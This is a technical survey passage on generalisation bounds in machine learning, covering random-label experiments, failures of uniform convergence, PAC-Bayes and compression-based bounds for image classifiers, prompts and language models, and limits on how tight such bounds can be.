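Some evidence supports Bottou's view that such findings can lead to better learning methods. In *Tight Combinatorial Generalization Bounds for Threshold Conjunction Rules*, Vorontsov and Ivahnenko (2011) used the splitting-and-connectivity bound to train classifiers built from rules such as "age above 60 and blood pressure above 140". Training scores each candidate rule by the examples it gets right and wrong, and they corrected these scores for the overfitting caused by tuning the thresholds. They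 could calculate the correction because the 5 to 10 lowest layers of errors account for nearly all of the bound. On six public datasets, it reduced the cross-validated error of weighted voting by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points and that of decision lists, which apply the first matching rule, by 0.7 to 3.5 points. The error fell in all twelve comparisons, although the smallest dataset has only 40 examples and is weak evidence on its own.

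## What do the bounds say about networks that can fit any labels?

Many large neural networks can produce every labeling of their training inputs. The number of labelings is then as high as it can be. A more careful proof gave a smaller bound for the problems in the previous section, but here no refinement of the proof can make a bound based on this number informative.

### The bound at the maximum count

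If a class produces all 2^n labelings of S, the complexity term in the theorem of Boucheron and colleagues is sqrt(6n ln 2/n), the 2.04 from the section on falsifiability. The sample size cancels, so the bound is useless however many examples there are. Even with no training errors and no confidence term, the bound is below 1 only if H(S) is below about 0.24n.

With n = 50,000, a bound of 0.1 requires H(S) to be at most about 120 bits out of a possible 50,000, ignoring the confidence term. Linear classifiers with nine weights meet this limit, with an entropy of 111 bits on 50,000 inputs in general position, but a tenth weight raises the entropy to 123 bits. Including the confidence term, which is 0.043 at delta = 0.05, lowers the limit to 39 bits. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and linear classifiers with one weight for each number have an entropy of about 16,600 bits on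 50,000 such images in general position. That is 0.33n, so the bound is vacuous even for linear classifiers on small images.

The version of the bound that uses Rademacher complexity and Massart's lemma has a smaller constant, but its complexity term is still sqrt(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, when the network can produce all 2^n labelings of the n sample points.

Better constants cannot make these bounds informative for networks that can fit any labels. Suppose the inputs are all different and fair coin flips determine the labels. Every classifier then has a true risk of 0.5, but a class that shatters the sample contains one with no training errors. For that classifier, a valid bound that depends only on the training error, T(S), n and delta must be at least 0.5. If the labels are correct instead of random, these four numbers are the same, so the bound is still at least 0.5, however accurate the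 classifier is. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a uniform convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

### Networks that fit random labels

This arithmetic matters only if real networks can fit arbitrary labels on real data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with a randomly chosen label for each image. The random labels are unrelated to the images, so expected accuracy on new images is at most 10%. The results below are for networks trained without explicit regularisation, that is, without any technique added to discourage overfitting.

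| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

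Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

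Explicit regularisation does not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels when trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. On CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels but did not stop the other networks. On the true labels, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them.

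Zhang and colleagues tried only a handful of the 10^50,000 possible labelings, but even one successful fit to a random labeling is strong evidence about how many the network can fit. If it could fit fewer than one in twenty, it would have had less than a 5% chance of fitting a random one. A successful fit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the network can fit at least a twentieth of all labelings. Since log₂ 20 is about 4.3, H(S) would be at least n − 4.3 with two categories.

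The experiment measures the empirical Rademacher complexity almost directly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is close to its maximum of 1 for many networks. If a network perfectly fits one set of 50,000 random signs, then Rad(S) is at least 0.989 with 95% confidence, by the single-draw estimate from the section on computing the count.

### A small network that can memorise

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels of n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The network has one hidden layer of n units. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof constructs the weights:

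1. Choose a direction in the input space along which all n inputs have different positions, and number the inputs in order of position. This direction uses d weights, which all the hidden units share.
2. Give each hidden unit a threshold, with the first threshold below the first input and each later threshold between two neighbouring inputs. A unit outputs the distance by which an input exceeds its threshold, or 0 if the input is below it. This uses n weights.
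3. Choose the n output weights one at a time. Only the first unit responds to the first input, so its weight can be set to give the right output there. The second input activates the first two units, and the second weight can correct whatever the first one produces. Each new weight fixes one more input without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

For example, take three inputs at positions 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The labels 1, 0, 1, which no interval can produce, require output weights of 2, −6 and 10. At position 3 the output is 2 × 2.5 − 6 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 1.

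For 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, the network in the theorem has 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem proves that this network can fit every labeling of any sample of n distinct inputs, so H(S) is exactly n. It does not prove that training would find the right weights, and it covers only a network designed for the purpose. The experiment shows that ordinary training does find such weights in standard networks, but only for the labelings tried. Neither result implies that a network trained on true labels will predict badly.

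The VC dimension of standard networks is also far too large to give a useful bound. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of networks with W weights, L layers and piecewise linear units such as ReLUs lies between c × WL ln(W/L) and C × WL ln W, where c and C are constants. For the network with three hidden layers in the table, WL alone is about 6.9 million, almost 140 times the number of training images. Once the VC dimension reaches 2n, the growth function G(2n) is 2^(2n) and the plain distribution-free bound exceeds 1. Experiments with random labels on the actual images give better evidence about H(S), because the VC dimension does not depend on the sample.

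### Counting only what training reaches

Even if a network can fit random labels, training it on real labels might reach only a small part of its class. Bottou's experiment with LeNet5 used this idea. After 2016, many researchers tried to prove bounds for the part that training reaches, usually by limiting the size of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave two reasons to doubt that this would work.

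The first was an experiment with five-layer networks on MNIST. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but two prominent bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, four times as much data cuts the test error by 45% and multiplies the bounds by at least 2.6. The bounds grew because training with more examples moved the weights further from their starting values. These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

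The second reason was a proof that, for some problems, a uniform bound fails even if it covers only the classifiers that training produces. The simplest case is a linear classifier with labels −1 and 1:

1. **The data.** Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D coordinates, with D much larger than n. Each is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise is about 32.
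2. **Training.** The weights start at 0, and each example adds y times its input to them. The signal part of the weights ends as 2nu, which points in the right direction. The noise part ends as the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
3. **Training examples.** The classifier is right when y times its score is positive. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product. The example's own noise is also in the weights, and contributes its squared length, about 32. The total is about 36, so the classifier gets every training example right.
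4. **New examples.** The signal again contributes 4. The new noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the weights, and contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32 × sqrt(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, this is about 1, so the true risk is about 4 in 100,000.
5. **The bad sample.** Let S′ be the training sample with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. The product is now about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in S′ wrong.

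The normal distribution is symmetric, so S′ is as likely a training sample as S. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction delta of samples, but they must be the same samples for every classifier. If delta is at most 1/4, the bound holds for both S and S′ at least half the time. The classifier trained on S almost always has a tiny true risk and gets everything in S′ wrong. The bound must therefore hold for some pair where this classifier has a true risk near 0 and an error rate of 1 on S′. A two-sided uniform bound, which limits how far the true risk can be above or below the sample error rate, must then be close to 1, even if it covers only classifiers whose true risk is tiny.

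The number of labelings also gives no useful bound here. If we reverse the noise of only some examples in S and train on the result, the new classifier gets exactly those examples wrong in the original S and the rest right. There are 2^n ways to choose which examples to reverse, all equally likely as training samples, and nearly all of them produce the corresponding pattern of errors when D is large enough. The classifiers that training reaches therefore produce nearly all labelings of S, so H(S) is essentially n.

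Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden ReLUs to tell which of two spheres an input came from. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. To build the bad sample, they moved each training input to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these wrong, although nobody had trained it to do so and the bad sample has the same distribution as the training sample.

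One conjecture is that deep networks are accurate because the boundary they learn is simple on a large scale, but that this boundary also has many tiny irregularities around the training inputs. New inputs rarely land in those irregularities, but a uniform bound has to allow for them because a different sample, just as likely as the training sample, would fall entirely inside them.

### Underestimating a good classifier

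The classifier in this construction has a tiny true risk but a very high error on the bad sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that a guarantee of accuracy has to exclude only the opposite case, where a classifier with high true risk has low error on the sample. A one-sided bound on R(h) − R_S(h) would be tiny for the classifiers in the example, because their true risks are tiny. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their proof does not cover one-sided bounds, but replied that existing techniques control both sides and are hard to make purely one-sided.

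Both points are correct, but a one-sided bound is easy here only because we already know that every classifier in the restricted class is accurate, which is what a generalisation bound is supposed to establish. The bounds based on T(S) are one-sided as stated, and they still fail because the count includes labelings that make a good classifier look bad.

### Replacing the classifier with a surrogate

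Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure but apply uniform convergence to a different classifier. They choose a surrogate Q that resembles the trained classifier h but depends less on the details of the sample, and split the average gap into three parts:

R(h) − R_S(h) = [ R(h) − R(Q) ] + [ R(Q) − R_S(Q) ] + [ R_S(Q) − R_S(h) ]

Only the middle part requires uniform convergence, and only over the surrogates. The first part is the difference in true risk between the two classifiers, and the third is the surrogate's extra training error.

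Their main classification example is a simplified version of the one above. The inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label depends on whether more than half the bits are 1. The mirror image of a string has every bit flipped. The trained classifier is wrong only on mirror images of its training inputs that are not themselves in the training set. With 1,000 training examples of 40 bits each, its true risk is at most about one in a billion. Yet the class of such classifiers has a VC dimension of at least n, because for any chosen subset of n inputs, training on a sample that contains the subset's mirror images can produce a classifier that is wrong on that subset.

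The surrogate uses only the last 40 − k bits of each training input. It redraws the first k bits at random, trains on the result and predicts with that classifier. This scatters the errors over many strings instead of concentrating them on the exact mirror images, so the surrogate can't have a very high error rate on any sample. On average its true risk equals that of the original, so the first part of the gap is 0. With k = 20, the bound on the expected gap is 0.7%, which is far above the true value but small enough to be informative. The proof uses Massart's lemma, which gives only a vacuous bound when applied to the original class.

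The method shows that uniform convergence can help explain generalisation even when it fails for the trained classifier. Constructing the surrogate requires knowing the input distribution and the labelling rule, so the method can explain why a known example works but can't give an analyst a bound from a sample alone.

### Covering only models that fit perfectly

Another reply keeps the trained model but narrows the class differently, to interpolating models of limited size, which fit the training data exactly. This removes the difficulty with bad samples, because the bound on a sample S no longer has to cover models that err on S.

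Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for linear regression, where the aim is to predict a number and the risk is the average squared error. The inputs and the noise in their model are normally distributed, and there are at least as many coordinates as examples. Let M be the average squared length of an input and B a limit on the length of the weight vector. With high probability, every linear model within this limit that fits the n training examples exactly has a true risk of at most about

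B² × M / n

with a correction factor that approaches 1 as n grows. To apply this, we need to know how long the weight vector must be to fit the data exactly. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and A the length of the true weight vector. If the inputs vary in far more than n directions, with no few directions dominating, a length of about A + σ sqrt(n/M) is enough. Substituting this for B gives

( σ + A × sqrt(M/n) )²

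Fitting the noise requires weights whose length grows like √n, but the bound divides the squared length by n, so the growth cancels and leaves σ². No model can have a lower risk than σ², because the noise in new examples is unpredictable. With σ = A = 1 and M = 100, the bound without its correction factors is 1.21 for n = 10,000 and 1.02 for n = 1,000,000. Those factors can be large. One of the constants in the theorem may be as high as 66, and the theorem would then give no guarantee for fewer than about 6,000 examples, even at delta = 0.25.

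This is a success for uniform convergence, since the model fits noisy data perfectly and the bound still approaches the best possible risk. But the proof depends on normally distributed inputs, and Koehler and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other distributions. A shorter weight vector also does not always indicate a better model. In regressions on MNIST that fitted the training labels exactly, Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the images increased the weight vector's length from about 220 to 390 but reduced the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. Preprocessing also changes the size of the inputs, so the two lengths are not directly comparable.

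Bartlett and Long proved a limit on bounds of this general kind. They studied the linear model that fits the data exactly with the shortest possible weight vector, and its excess risk, which is the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest possible. Their theorem covers any bound on this excess risk that depends only on the trained model, n and delta, holds for a broad family of distributions, and does not deteriorate quickly with more data. For some well-behaved distributions, the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

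The proof compares two situations. In one, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a new input never repeats a training input, and fitting the noise does little harm. In the other, all inputs come from a fixed pool whose size is proportional to n, so new inputs often repeat old ones. For an input that appeared once in training, the model predicts the old noisy label, and its expected squared error on a new label is twice the noise variance, so the model is clearly worse than the best one. Bartlett and Long construct the two situations so that the trained models have the same distribution in both. A bound that depends only on the model must be large in the second situation, so it must also be large in the first.

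Koehler and colleagues explain that their result is consistent with Bartlett and Long's theorem. The theorem rules out bounds that use the training error, whereas a bound for interpolating models uses the fact that this error is 0. The assumption of normally distributed inputs also rules out the fixed pool. An analyst who wants the smaller bound must therefore know something about the distribution that they cannot learn from the trained model.

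### The dispute over explanation

By 2025 the main disagreement was no longer about VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that neither explains why networks that can fit noise predict well, but denies that this requires a new theory. Wilson argues that bounds known for decades already explain it, because they charge for the particular classifier that training selects instead of for the size of the class. (The next section describes these bounds and the figures they give.)

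Wilson also argues that the behaviour is not specific to neural networks. One example is a degree-150 polynomial fitted with a penalty that increases with the power of x. It can fit pure noise exactly, but when the data follow a simple curve it uses mainly the low powers and predicts well. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that training favours some solutions without excluding any from the class. The preference need not come from the training algorithm. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew network weights at random until they found some that fitted the data, and these networks predicted about as well as trained ones.

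In a 2021 update of their paper, which Wilson quotes, Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure meant to explain generalisation must give different results for natural and random labels. T(S) fails this test because it is defined by the inputs alone. A measure that depends on the selected classifier can pass, because fitting random labels generally requires a more complicated classifier.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that this kind of explanation is incomplete. In the classical theory, a small class guarantees a small gap for any distribution, without assuming that the world is simple. If the class is badly chosen, the training error will be high. The newer explanations instead rely on the simplicity of an individual model, such as a short description or a small weight vector. Whether a model has a short description depends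 on the language used to describe it, and preferring models that are short in one language helps only if the data suit that language. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling this preference "Occam's razor" hides the assumption that the data suit the language, instead of justifying it.

They apply the objection to the bounds that Wilson recommends. These are small only if a model that fits the data is also compressible under a weighting chosen in advance, and whether it is depends on the problem. The bounds are still valid, since they hold for any weighting fixed before seeing the data. If the weighting suits the problem badly, the analyst will see a large bound. The objection is therefore that the bound does not explain why it is small for real images and text.

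Sterkenburg and colleagues also give a more general argument against bounds on the gap. If noise makes 10% the lowest possible true risk, a classifier with no training errors has a gap of at least 10%, however large the sample. They conclude that such bounds must be vacuous. That conclusion is too strong, because an upper bound of 11% on the true risk would be very informative when no classifier can do better than 10%. For linear regression, Koehler and colleagues proved a bound that approaches the noise level.

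## Can a bound do better by weighting classifiers instead of counting labelings?

The older bounds that Wilson recommends change one step in the finite-class proof. That proof divides the allowed failure probability, delta, equally among N classifiers, but the union bound does not require equal shares. An analyst can give larger shares to the classifiers that seem most likely to fit, which makes the bounds for those classifiers smaller.

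### The weighted union bound

Before seeing the data, give each classifier h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1.

1. Apply the bound for one fixed classifier to h, with failure probability delta × P(h). This replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/delta).
2. Add up the failure probabilities. The total is delta times the sum of the weights, which is at most delta.
3. So with probability at least 1 − delta, for every h with a positive weight,

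R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/delta)) / (2n) )

Langford calls this the Occam's razor bound. The list of classifiers can be infinite. If there are N classifiers and each has weight 1/N, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln N and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. With n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, the added term is 0.043 for a classifier with weight 1/2, 0.070 for one with weight 1/1,000 and 0.124 for one with weight 10^−12.

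One way to set the weights is with a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If a classifier with an L-bit codeword gets weight 2^−L, the weights sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then 0.693L, so a classifier with a short description has a small bound even if the class shatters the sample. The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. There are too few codewords much shorter than n bits to cover most of the 2^n labelings, so a classifier that fits coin-flip labels will nearly always need about n bits. The added term is then about 0.59, which correctly allows for a true risk of one half.

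A short enough description is hard to find. With 50,000 examples, the description can be only about 1,440 bits (180 bytes) long if the added term is to stay within 0.1. The small Inception network in the previous section has 1.65 million weights, which take up 53 million bits at 32 bits each.

Langford describes a trained decision tree by the sequence of choices the algorithm made during training. The resulting bound was never vacuous on a collection of standard datasets, and on some of the smaller ones it was tighter than a test-set bound that used 20% of the data.

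### Weights on the labelings of a sample

Weighting the labelings of S directly has the same problem as replacing N with T(S), because the labelings depend on the inputs. The solution is again to pool the training inputs with a second set and weight the labelings of the pooled inputs.

*PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) expresses this as a communication problem. One person knows the inputs and the labels, another knows only the inputs, and the bound depends on how many bits the first must send to convey the labels. If all possible labelings have codewords of equal length, the result is the counting bound. Langford's page *Quantitative Prediction Bounds* lists VC dimension, PAC-Bayes, sample compression and Occam's razor bounds as cases of the same framework.

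The code may use the pooled inputs, but it must not depend on which of them are in the training half. Otherwise, it could give its shortest codeword to the labeling that follows some rule on the training inputs and reverses it on the test inputs. If the rule were correct, that labeling would have no training errors and be wrong on every test input.

A text-sorting experiment by Banerjee and Langford, in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*, shows how short such codes can be. They grouped about 3,000 messages from newsgroups on atheism, baseball and space into three clusters without using the labels. They then used half of the messages for training and gave each cluster the most common label among its training messages. Three clusters with three possible labels each allow only 27 descriptions, or 4.75 bits. For the best of ten runs of one algorithm, the bound on the test error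 was 4.9% at delta = 0.1, whereas always guessing the same newsgroup gives an error of 66.7%. Accounting for the choice among ten runs adds 3.3 bits and raises the bound to 5.5%. This bound covers the labels actually assigned to that test set.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

Neural networks have real-valued weights, and under a continuous distribution P any single setting has probability 0, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a randomised classifier, which draws a new h from a distribution Q for every prediction. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) In Langford's version, with probability at least 1 − delta, for every Q at once,

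kl( R_S(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q, P) + ln((n+1)/delta) ) / n

- P, the prior, is a distribution over classifiers that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. It need not express anyone's beliefs.
- Q, the posterior, is any distribution over classifiers, and the analyst may choose it using the sample.
- R_S(Q) and R(Q) are the average training error and the average true risk of classifiers drawn from Q.
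- KL(Q, P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers drawn from Q. It measures how far Q has moved from P.
- kl(q, p) is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) when p is larger than q, and 0 otherwise. It measures how far apart the two error rates are.

Because kl(q, p) is at least 2(p − q)² when p exceeds q, R(Q) exceeds R_S(Q) by at most the square root of half the right-hand side. If Q always picks the same classifier h, KL(Q, P) is ln(1/P(h)), as in the weighted union bound.

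KL(Q, P) can be small even for a network with many parameters. Suppose P makes one parameter normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If that parameter must be 1 to within about 0.1, it adds 2.3 nats to KL(Q, P), and each further decimal place of precision adds about 2.3 more. A parameter whose value doesn't matter can keep its prior distribution, which adds nothing.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks…*, used this to obtain the first informative bounds for overparameterised networks. One of their networks, with 600 hidden units and about 472,000 parameters, learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They centred P on the random starting weights and Q on the trained weights, then adjusted Q to minimise the bound. The average training error under Q was 2.8% and KL(Q, P) was 5,144, or about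 0.01 per parameter. The right-hand side is then 0.094, which limits the true risk to 16.1%.

The randomised network misclassified 3.4% of test images, so the bound is nearly five times its test error. The bound also does not apply to the original network, whose test error was 1.8%. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) reports that later PAC-Bayes bounds for unperturbed networks were vacuous or not very tight.

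### Weighting labelings by how often random parameters produce them

Valle-Pérez and Louis instead use a distribution over the functions that a network can compute. Let w be the probability that a network with parameters drawn at random from P labels the whole training sample correctly. w is large when many parameter settings produce the correct labeling.

Their bound assumes that some classifier in the class is perfect. With probability at least 1 − delta over samples, all but a share γ of the classifiers that fit the sample, as weighted by P, satisfy

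−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/w) + ln n + ln(1/delta) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

A short argument explains most of the terms. A classifier with true risk above r fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − r)^n, so the expected weight of such classifiers that fit the sample is also at most (1 − r)^n. By Markov's inequality, their weight exceeds (1 − r)^n/delta with probability at most delta. Dividing this bound by w, the total weight of the classifiers that fit, bounds the share of that weight held by classifiers with risk above r. Setting the resulting bound equal to γ and taking logarithms gives the formula without ln n and with n in place of n − 1. The full formula includes ln n and uses n − 1 to allow r to be chosen after seeing the sample.

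The bound can use a weight that depends only on the labeling of S because it covers most of the classifiers that produce that labeling, rather than all. If n = 10,000, w = 2^−1000 and δ and γ are both 0.05, the bound on the true risk is 6.8%. If all 2^n labelings had equal weight, the bound would be slightly above one half, which is no better than guessing.

Computing the KL term over functions instead of parameters never increases it and can greatly reduce it, because many parameter settings compute the same function. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound was informative and tracked changes in error across datasets, sample sizes and architectures. However, the theorem covers networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, and ordinary training does not sample them exactly this way. The bound also cannot reflect the choice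 of training algorithm. Sampling cannot measure a weight as small as 2^−1000, so Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on approximations. They describe the evidence on rigour and ease of computation as inconclusive.

### Compressed image classifiers and prompts

Compression makes the weighted bound usable on larger problems. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed a network for the 1,000 ImageNet categories to an effective size of 350 kilobytes. They obtained an upper bound of 96.5% on the error of the compressed network with random noise in its weights, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing.

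A prompt takes much less information to specify than a network. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify a photograph by comparing it with prompts such as "a photo of a cat", and an analyst can search for the wording that works best. If CLIP was fixed before the sample was drawn, only the prompts need weights. When all ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) get equal weight, the natural log of one over each weight is 108. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and delta = 0.05, the bound on the true error is only 0.7 percentage points above the training error.

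Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, took the weights from a language model, which gives natural wording more weight. Their bounds for ImageNet classifiers were often within a few percentage points of the test error. The bounds limit the classification error of the model as used, without compressing or randomising it. They would not hold if CLIP's training had included the sample.

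*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts can make bounds with uninformative priors vacuous for small samples, and proposes more informative priors. With 100 examples, the ten-token prompt above would add 0.75 to the bound under equal weights. It would add 0.46 if a language model gave its tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/50.

### Language models

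A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, so the bounds apply to smoothed predictions, which mix in a small uniform probability for every token.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters so that only a few adjustable numbers had to be stored. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. They bounded the loss at 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing, and the next-token prediction error at 96.4%. These bounds are informative but far from the performance of a useful model.

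Later bounds count tokens instead of documents, which makes the sample far larger. Tokens in a text are not independent, so these bounds concern the expected loss on the next token given the contexts that occurred in training. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived one with the following form:

smoothed risk ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C

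V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is the description length in nats per training token, plus a small confidence term. The gap therefore depends on the compressed model's size relative to its training data.

Finzi and colleagues stored each parameter in 4 bits. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so C is 4 × 0.693/20, or 0.139. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the gap is then 2.03 natural units plus 0.37Σ. At 1 bit per parameter, it would be 0.64 plus 0.19Σ. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

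In July 2026, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, reached a rate near 1 bit per parameter by describing the training process instead of the parameters:

1. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a "student" model's starting weights, its training rule and a random seed.
2. At each step, the student generates numbered candidate batches of text. A "teacher" model trained on real data guides the choice of one, in such a way that the chosen batch follows the teacher's distribution.
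3. The code records only the number of the chosen batch. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it costs very little when they nearly agree.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. The receiver can rebuild the student from the recorded numbers, without the teacher.

The code length does not depend directly on the number of parameters. Larger students needed shorter codes to reach the same loss, because they learned more from each example. In compute-optimal training, the bound improved as models grew to more than a billion parameters. It was also smaller than an idealised bound that assumed the parameters could be stored in 4 bits each without losing accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, which predicts gradual overfitting.

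This is the strongest of these language-model results, but it covers the student and not the teacher. The code length was also calculated without encoding the models, because encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence at each step.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to a later stage of training, in which a model learns from answers that a program can check. The model's own behaviour affects the data it learns from, so the usual assumption of independent examples fails. The method relies on TinyLoRA, a form of training that heavily compresses the changes to the model.

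| Work | What the bound covers | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomised network | Classification error, two classes | 16.1%; test error 3.4% |
| Valle-Pérez and Louis | Most networks that fit the sample, weighted by P | Classification error, two classes | Informative on five image datasets |
| Zhou and colleagues | Compressed network with noise | Classification error, 1,000 classes | 96.5% |
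| Akinwande and colleagues | CLIP with the chosen prompt, as used | Classification error | Often within a few points of test error |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed language model | Smoothed loss per token | 12.1 bits; uniform guessing 15.6 |
| Finzi and colleagues | Language model stored in 4 bits per parameter | Smoothed loss per token | Gap of about 2.03 + 0.37Σ in the example above |
| Qiu and colleagues | Student language model | Smoothed loss per token | Smaller than the idealised 4-bit bound |

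### Reaching the model actually used

A bound for a compressed classifier g can also apply to the original classifier h if the two rarely disagree. Whenever h errs, either g errs too or the two disagree, so R(h) is at most R(g) plus the probability of disagreement. Estimating that probability requires new inputs but no labels. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses this argument with surrogate classifiers, in the role of g, that have their own guarantees.

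*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a language model's loss through a surrogate that uses only P concepts from a pool of m. The main complexity term is B × sqrt( (P ln(em/P) + ln(2/delta)) / (2n) ), where B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of examples. With P = 100, m = 16,000 and n = 100,000, this term is about 0.055B. The bound also includes the surrogate's training loss, its measured difference from the model and an allowance for concepts missing from the pool. The theorem needs two assumptions about the model and its concepts, so it is less general than a compression bound.

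### How tight can these bounds be?

Langford proved that the weighted union bound cannot be much improved without further information. In the proof, each classifier uses one feature of the input, and the features err independently given the label. The proof sets each classifier's true risk at the level where its bound fails with probability delta × P(h). Because the failures are independent, at least one occurs with probability at least delta − delta². At delta = 0.05 this is 4.75%, close to the 5% that the bound allows.

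Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. For overparameterised models, no bound that depends only on the training sample and the learned classifier can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

For example, suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, the correct rule is a random labeling of them, and the sample contains 1,000 examples. One learner always outputs the same rule, which happens to be correct, so its true risk is 0. Another learner fits the sample and labels every other input by tossing a coin, so its true risk is about one half. In both cases, the learned classifier is a random labeling that fits the sample perfectly, so the two learners can't be distinguished using only the sample and the classifier. A valid bound computed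 from these alone must be about one half or more for the coin-tossing learner, and therefore also for the perfect one.

Letting the bound depend on the algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns some distributions well, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

These theorems are consistent with the informative results above, which are for particular models and datasets, because a bound can be tight only where its weights suit the problem. In the example with a million inputs, a weighted bound would be small for the first learner if its rule had a large weight. But at most 2^100 of the 2^1,000,000 possible rules can have codewords of 100 bits or fewer, so the bound must be large for almost all the other rules.

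Valle-Pérez and Louis had already given conditions under which their bound is nearly tight. Suppose a learner picks at random from the classifiers that fit the training data, with probabilities proportional to P, and its average error falls in proportion to n^−a, with a between 0 and 1. Under mild further conditions, the bound falls at the same rate and is about 1/(1 − a) times the error in large samples. For a = 0.5, the bound is about twice the error. The error can fall at this rate only if P suits the data.

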